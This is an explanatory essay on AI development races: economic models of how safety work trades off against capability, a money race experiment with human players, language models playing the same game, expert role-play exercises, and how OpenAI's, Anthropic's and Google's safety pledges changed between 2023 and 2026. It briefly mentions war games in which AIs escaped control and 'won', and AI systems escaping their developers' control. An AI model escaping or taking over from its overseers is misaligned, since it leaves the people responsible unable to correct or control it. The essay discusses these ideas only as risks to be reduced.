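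A better technique can raise total risk in this model, but only if the technique works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

*Notes on risk compensation* gets the same result with only one lab. The lab chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. The lab's payoff is C + k if everyone survives and 0 if not, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or no AI if S is below k.

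Suppose k is 1. With S at 1, the lab builds nothing and survival is certain. With S at 2, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. Doubling safety work, S, to 4 leads the lab to choose a capability of 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. If capability above 3 is useless, however, raising S from 4 to 8 leaves capability at 3, and the chance of survival rises to 69 percent. Aviation followed a similar path. If planes had stayed as dangerous as the first prototypes, few people would have flown and few would have died in crashes. Crashes became more common once flying was safe enough to be popular, and later safety work made each flight much safer.

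One reader of the essay objected that AI developers had little restraint to give up, and that safety research can also make people more careful by showing them how large the danger is. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change as AI's potential benefits and dangers grew. OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026, which suggests that there is now at least some restraint to lose.

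### Cheaper compute and subsidies

A government that wants more safety research might make compute cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a model where competing developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Two formulas describe what the compute produces:

- performance = B × (performance compute)^β
- odds of no disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

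A and B measure how productive a developer is, α and β measure how much extra compute helps, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the world more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if it is less.

If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a lab that doubles its compute and divides it as before lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by 16 percent. To keep the odds steady while doubling the compute it spends on performance, the lab needs 2.8 times as much safety compute. With a fixed safety share, the odds would therefore keep falling as labs grew. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling all the compute raises the odds by 19 percent, so a fixed share is enough to keep them from falling.

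Nobody has measured θ for the most dangerous failures. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size, which supports the case for cheaper compute. But avoiding harmful answers in a chat is much easier than keeping control of a system that can outthink its developers.

A very large subsidy for just one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can barely compete and the favored developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can make things worse. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidizing the stronger developer is usually better than helping the weaker one catch up, because developers in a close race spend less on safety. In some of these cases, though, no subsidy is best.

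In the model, subsidizing the more careful developer works reliably only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks it is, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If "careful" instead means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to subsidize the less careful developer, because a reckless developer that falls behind cuts its safety spending much more than a careful one would.

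These subsidies lower the price of compute for any use. A discount only for developers who commit to a level of safety would be closer to a real reallocation, but Jensen and colleagues leave that for later work. They also solved the model numerically for many sets of inputs, so there may be exceptions to their results.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how many firms are racing.

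### When safety research makes models more capable

Compute meant for safety can also end up advancing capabilities, because some safety research makes models more capable or easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year it used the method to train ChatGPT.

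RLHF, a method with roots in safety research, helped create the product that set off much of today's race. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may also have made labs comfortable releasing more capable models, because it made the models more reliable. This is plausible, but it is hard to show that a lab would otherwise have held a model back. Customers wanted models that follow instructions, so labs would probably have found some way to provide them. RLHF also made models better at refusing dangerous requests.

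Labs can also mistake capability gains for progress on safety, or present them as such. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability and training compute. A lab could train a bigger model, score better on such a benchmark and report progress on safety. The study recommends that safety researchers work on problems where scores don't improve just because models become more capable.

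An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If bigger models tell fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But such progress comes with ordinary capability research, so it is no reason to move compute to safety. Under Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capability work, a lab could not claim credit for it.

Leakage also makes it harder to set a good safety share. Gan models a regulator who must fix a lab's split of compute before knowing how safety research works. Without leakage, this ignorance adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the main case. With leakage, it can add 5.9 points. Safety work that speeds up capability delays progress less, and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about the leakage would have required more safety work. In this exercise, finding out whether safety research leaks is more valuable than finding out how productive it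 is.

### When customers reward safety

Safety that helps sell a product may not need a shift of compute and talent from capabilities. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it in their products. The firms might be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Each mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation, and both the agency and the provider can pay for more safety training to make mistakes rarer.

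Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. An agency that makes fewer costly mistakes can take sales from the others, which benefits that agency but adds nothing to the industry's profit.

This is the opposite of what happens in the race models, because here a firm bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Safety training in this model also doesn't make the product less useful. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes, which would hurt every firm no matter which one caused them.

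The model's results are less encouraging for the provider, which is in the position of a frontier lab. The provider may invest too little in safety training because the training helps every agency, but the provider's fees recover only part of that benefit. In the model, a legal minimum for safety raises this investment, but a strict minimum also cuts profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

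### What safety costs in the race

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations are given no weight. How much a country should be willing to spend is a separate question from how much the spending would affect its place in a race, and some estimates of that effect are very small.

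In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the writer Scott Alexander estimates what safety laws would cost American labs. Under the laws discussed in 2025, labs would have to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Based on the budgets of two nonprofits that run such tests, he guesses that a large lab would pay about $25 million for the same work. That is around a thousandth or less of the $25 to $75 billion he expects GPT-6 to cost to train.

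People at AI labs told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would bring the real cost closer to 1 percent. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards. Selling advanced American chips to China, by contrast, could shrink the compute advantage to about twofold. Some of the rules might even help the United States, since better security makes models harder to steal.

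This seems about right for testing and disclosure, but moving a large share of research to safety would slow capability progress more. Suppose American labs raised safety from 6 to 25 percent of their research compute and took the increase entirely from capability research. By Greenblatt's formula, capability progress would slow by about 10 percent if no staff moved, so a year's progress would take between five and six weeks longer. If staff moved in the same proportion, progress would slow by about 20 percent, and a year's progress would take three months longer.

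Alexander put the American lead at one to two years. If the US slowed by 20 percent and China kept its pace, that lead would last five to ten years. But by December 2026, the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind the American frontier. A six-month lead would last about two and a half years, which is still longer than the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model.

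## Race experiments with people, language models and role-play

The labs in these models work out their best response and follow it, but real people may misjudge the danger, copy a rival or panic when they fall behind. Researchers have looked for such behavior by having people play small races for money, by putting language models in the same game, and by asking experts to act as labs and governments.

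### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play rival companies in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see each other's choice. A Safe move takes a company one step forward and an Unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race has nine rounds. Whoever has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

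Players also earn a few points each round. Two Safe players get 1 point each, and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If only one plays Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6. Unsafe therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does. Its risk comes only at the end, when a player may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Only players who win or tie can have a setback. The chance of one is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

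In this invented race, the maximum risk is 60 percent:

| Round | Company A | Company B | Steps so far (A, B) | Points so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5, 6 | 8.4, 6.6 |

The race ends after round 5 and A wins by half a step, bringing its total to 108.4 points. But A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36 percent chance of losing everything and ends up with 69 points on average. B is certain to keep its 6.6 points, worth 13 pence. If B had also played Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied, and B would have averaged 37 points after allowing for its own 36 percent risk.

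Each company would have had 55 points with no risk if both had played Safe throughout, but an average of 24 if both had played Unsafe throughout. At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, the companies do better if both play Safe. At 10 percent, they do slightly better if both play Unsafe, with 61 points each instead of 59 in a race of average length.

Holding back unconditionally invites a rival to take advantage. Suppose one player plays Safe in every round of a nine-round race with a 60 percent maximum risk. A rival who plays Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with less than a 7 percent chance of a setback, and averages 103 points instead of 59.

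### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90 percent maximum risk than at 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. They measured those attitudes by letting each person pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

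The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Players' choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk and allow for the two players in a pair influencing each other. People from South Africa made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

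This is some evidence against the idea that labs will slow down once they see how dangerous the race is. In Gan's model, a higher risk gives every lab more reason to wait, but in this experiment, raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect. However, participants got only £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, so they had little reason to do the calculations that a company's board might do.

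The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail, which makes chance findings more likely. The best-supported result is that players were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the rival's previous move is 0.607 in log-odds, so the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times (e^0.607) as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

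That figure is for a player whose own last move was Safe. A simpler regression, with one figure for all players, gives an odds ratio of 2.3. But the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a ratio of only 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Players probably copied their rivals, but how strongly is uncertain.

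Copying can help a lab that shifts resources to safety, because a Safe move in these experiments also made the rival more likely to play Safe next. The four-premise argument assumes that rivals carry on as before when one lab holds back. Some of these players changed their play in response, though many didn't. Across all groups, players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time, and a player who stayed Safe against a persistently Unsafe rival lost half a step every round.

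The evidence that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. In the fullest regression, being one step further behind multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by 1.3 when both players' last moves were Safe (p = 0.048). Without the player's round 1 move as a control, the effect is no longer significant (p = 0.11). In the simpler regressions, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, but that isn't significant at the usual level either.

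One difficulty is that players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders in any round include many people who were inclined to play Unsafe anyway. This can hide the effect of position on a player's next choice. An experiment could avoid the problem by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

The rule that only winners suffer setbacks also limits how far the results apply to AI. At 90 percent maximum risk, a player facing a rival who always plays Unsafe can do well by finishing just behind. A player who starts Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points in a nine-round race, while one who always plays Unsafe ties and averages only 6.8. Real labs can't protect themselves from another lab's catastrophe by coming second. They also lack the strongest private reason for care in the experiment, which is that a reckless winner suffers the whole loss from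 its own setback.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People fell in between, at 56 percent.

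The models also responded differently to risk. This table shows the share of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with a published breakdown. The figures for people exclude the first round, and each model figure comes from only ten races.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
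| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe on nearly every move when risk was low and on almost none when it was high. This is close to the strategy that would earn a pair the most points. But two copies of one model are likely to make the same choice without any agreement, so restraint is much easier for them than for two companies.

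The models' games also differed from people's in ways the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Nearly all of the games played by the two Claude models fell into just two patterns, each starting with both players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but about half of its games fit none of the patterns.

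A single instruction could matter more than everything else about the race. The researchers told some models how much appetite for risk their company's executive had, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (about −0.02).

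Some models may not understand the game well enough for their moves to count as strategy. The researchers gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of the questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The researchers also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. With these labels, telling the game as a different story changed the model's moves when P meant Safe, but not when Q did.

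Stronger models can probably keep track of a game this simple. The more serious problem is that they are sensitive to an instruction about the executive, so whoever writes the prompt can largely decide whether a simulated lab races. Language models are cheap to run in thousands of races, but they are a poor substitute for people in this game.

### Adding more players

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of companies grew.

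These numbers can't settle the disagreement between race models over whether more labs make a race more dangerous, because adding companies also changed the points earned each round. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point a round when there are two companies, a third of a point when there are three, and nothing when there are four, and loses 0.2 points when there are five. A change in behavior could come from this rather than from the number of rivals.

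In the larger races, GPT-5-nano without any instruction about risk chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when in last place. When the prompt described a more risk-taking executive, leaders chose Unsafe more often than those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that players who often choose Unsafe end up in the lead, the same problem as with people. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

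### Experts acting as labs and governments

Researchers have less control over the rules in role-play exercises, but the players know the subject and can bargain, threaten and bluff. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments (such as the United States and China) and AI developers (such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu) that are all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play and got fixed rules the following year.

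The game's three lead facilitators reviewed the sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the technology companies generally began to race each other. They kept "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

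The fact that players raced is weak evidence, because the designers built the game around racing conditions and meant it partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. How teams treated safety is more informative, since players could have kept to what they told governments. However, this evidence is the facilitators' judgment of a pattern across many sessions, not a measurement of how much of its budget each team spent on safety. If real companies behave the same way, their public statements about safety are a poor guide to their spending, and audited figures on compute would be much more useful.

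The race models leave out military action. In them, a lab can only speed up or slow down when a rival pulls ahead. If a government might instead attack the leader's data centers, a large lead is less valuable and more dangerous than those models assume.

RAND runs a larger series of exercises, Day After AGI, in which groups of participants act as the US president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 sessions covering nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. These exercises test how a government reacts to a crisis, so they offer little evidence on how competing labs would divide their chips between capabilities and safety.

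### Adding agreements and penalties

Players in the two-player race can't make enforceable promises, but role-play allows agreements, and the AI Futures Project has used it to explore them. A participant in two of its games described very different endings. In the first, an unusually worried and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was worried and competent, while the American government and labs behaved roughly as the organizers expect them to in reality. China couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

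According to this player, China failed because it had less compute and less influence over other countries, and so had nothing to offer an American leader who didn't fear losing control of AI. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act, and one of the organizers thought China could have bargained harder. The games suggest that an agreement depends heavily on whether the party in the lead wants one, but they are weak evidence because there were only two and the organizers decided in advance how worried each government would be.

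*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) adds regulation to games played by language models. If those models are as sensitive to wording as the ones in the race experiment, their behavior is unreliable evidence of how companies would respond to a regulator.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to their experiment. Its payoffs show roughly how large a penalty would need to be. At 60 percent maximum risk, the threat that a rival will copy an Unsafe move isn't quite enough to keep both players Safe. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move raises a player's average earnings by 44 points. A fine of more than 44 points, or 88 pence, would remove that temptation if players paid it for every Unsafe move.

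That is easy to arrange in the game, because both players see every move, but labs can hide much of what they do. If only half of all breaches were detected, the fine would have to exceed 88 points, which is more than a player earns over an entire race in which both players show restraint.

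## What became of AI companies' safety pledges, 2023 to mid-2026

AI companies faced no fine for breaking the safety pledges they made from 2023 onward, just as players in that experiment faced none for playing Unsafe. The companies wrote the pledges themselves, mostly judged their own compliance and could change the terms. Their record shows how voluntary commitments fared while rivals kept advancing, although competition was rarely the only pressure on the companies.

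### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

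The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, excluding anything it added later. The wording also left the schedule open. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, as it did in 2025, then by mid-2024 the 20 percent schedule would have given the team about 7 percent of the company's compute, and the 5 percent schedule less than 2 percent.

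Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to a fifth of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but senior executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If that means a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, it is close to the 5-percent-a-year reading and far below what most people thought OpenAI had promised.

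Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. The company then disbanded their team, which had about 25 people and was ten months old, and moved its members to other groups. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by late August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. When US senators asked that summer whether it would honor the pledge, it replied that the 20 percent had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. The announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT as additional, so counting that work toward the 20 percent would be a loose reading of the original promise.

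OpenAI said the reorganization had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes takes the case for this seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it. But without a separate team there is no team budget, so outsiders have even less to compare with the promise.

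OpenAI's later safety teams have also been unstable. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

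### Chips, products and a boardroom fight

Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That fits the four-premise argument, in which a lab facing rivals moves its resources back to whatever keeps it ahead.

The timing points at least as strongly to a quarrel inside the company. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after this, and that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from the start.

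OpenAI's leaders may also have stopped believing in this kind of research, or may never have believed in it much. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied on testing models under development and put less emphasis on theoretical work for future ones. Altman later told The New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew.

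Competition explains well why chips were scarce, but not why a team that had been publicly promised compute had its requests refused so consistently. The boardroom fight and Altman's views seem to matter more for that. If the promise had included a yearly figure, it might have survived the loss of Sutskever, because the team could have shown that it was owed chips.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

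Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described capability levels at which models would become more dangerous and the safeguards each level would require, and it said Anthropic would stop if those safeguards weren't ready. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

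The policy led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. In May 2025 the company activated a set called ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet its own standard, it built better classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says it did this alone and at reasonable cost.

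The terms kept changing, though. This table lists the main changes affecting the promise to pause and how outsiders or staff could check it.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards lag, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full testing moves from every three months to every six; the exception for reckless rivals becomes wider |
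| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The ASL-3 security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause and adds regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Anthropic states that it may still pause; an oversight trust gains power to request outside review; fewer employees must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports |

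Some of the other changes made the policy stricter, such as a threshold added in 2024 for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had missed some of its requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. These lapses were small, but they show that Anthropic usually responded to a rule that fit badly by rewriting it.

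Anthropic's main reason for the February 2026 rewrite was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic is applying something close to the four-premise argument to itself.

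In the same passage, Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company had never lost ground by pausing under the policy. So the episode is evidence that a lab will abandon a promise because it expects to lose ground to competitors by keeping it, which is a weaker finding than if the lab had abandoned the promise after actually losing ground.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. The US government had shifted its focus toward competitiveness and growth. A company might also be unable to build some of the higher safeguards alone. RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

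On February 10, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one and dropped the obligation.

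### How critics read the change

The harshest reading is that Anthropic removed the rule just as it was about to matter. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the new position as being willing to release potentially unsafe models if someone else has done so first. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because ways of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities.

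Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were negative about the new policy at first but ended up fairly positive. They point out that the old promise always had an escape clause. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

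They also explain how the old rule could make the company less honest. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a pause, a lab has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is high and carry on, which is worse for safety at that moment but gives everyone else better information. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether anyone acts on the information. Anthropic also still largely evaluates itself, and the policy required outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

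The best argument against the change is that a lab actually stopping, despite serious harm to itself, would have given governments much stronger evidence of danger than a report could. Williams and Freund accept this but had doubted that Anthropic would ever stop.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the decision with threats from the US Department of Defense. The two events were close together, but Painter had already reviewed a draft of the rewrite, and Anthropic's published reasons concern other developers, weak tests and slow regulation. Pressure from the Pentagon may have made the company less willing to limit its own choices, but it seems a poor explanation for the rewrite as a whole.

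### What a rival's recklessness permits

All three leading labs now have policies that depend partly on what other labs do. OpenAI's current clause on this dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still linked to the 2025 version. The table uses that version, Google's April 2026 framework and Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

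| Lab | What matters about rivals | What the lab may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own requirements | Confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
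| Google DeepMind | Other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | It may count this as a reason to judge its own model's added risk acceptable | Google weighs it with other evidence, such as how well its own safeguards work |
| Anthropic | All rivals with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, or no rival is close to having such a model | It must match the rivals' protection in the first case, or make a strong safety case in the second, and delay if it can't | It needs strong or clear evidence about the rivals, and the second duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead |

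OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a high safety standard but includes a clause that lets the company lower it in response to a rival. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was relaxing its rules, which would let outsiders object. It would also have to stay safer than the rival, though this is a weak requirement if the rival has almost no safeguards.

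The clause in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is based on marginal risk, the danger one more model adds to what already exists. This makes sense for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to the least protected model, so a second unprotected model of the same ability adds less danger than the first did. But if several labs reason this way, each can use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

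Marginal risk is a much worse guide to AI systems that might escape their developers' control. Each lab's system could escape separately, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make that less likely. Google's framework partly reflects this. Google considers rivals' weak safeguards when it judges the risk of misuse by outside users, but doesn't list them as a consideration when deciding whether to deploy a model that could automate AI research. It does consider them in both cases when deciding how well to protect a model from theft.

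In Polborn's race model, relaxing after a rival has relaxed is harmless, while in Gan's it adds to the danger.

Anthropic's version works the other way, starting from safeguards the company can maintain alone and promising more if conditions allow. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead. This resembles the most hopeful case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader gains by slowing down until its rival catches up. But Anthropic needs clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, and rivals keep their strongest models private for months. The policy's promise to match careful rivals applies only if every rival at the frontier is careful, so a single reckless lab is enough to cancel it. Anthropic also promises real effort to match any better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost, but does not promise to delay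 for it.

### Testing in days

Competition affects safety testing most directly, because a lab can't release a model while waiting for the results. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. Some testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model. People familiar with the work attributed the shorter testing time to competitive pressure.

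OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. It was also updating its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and argued that testing had to keep up. This is a fair point about small updates, and people needn't spend a week on a test that a computer can run in an hour. But testers looking for new ways to misuse a model still need time. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

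Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from its own tests. It doubled the maximum gap between full rounds from three months to six because the shorter gap had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The longer gap could also let a dangerous ability go unnoticed for longer. The two labs are hard to compare because one figure measures how long testers get and the other measures how often they start.

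Shortened testing is the clearest effect of competition among these cases. Rivals' releases give a lab an immediate reason to hurry, the people involved named that reason, and no boardroom dispute is needed to explain the shorter tests. Outsiders can't tell how much the lost weeks of testing reduced safety.

### How well companies kept joint promises

In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing, security and risk research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used public disclosures to score the 16 companies that eventually signed. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, a year after it disbanded its Superalignment team.

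Both facts can be true because the commitments didn't include any amount of compute. A company could score well by publishing reports and running a bug bounty. Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security they didn't describe, since the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct.

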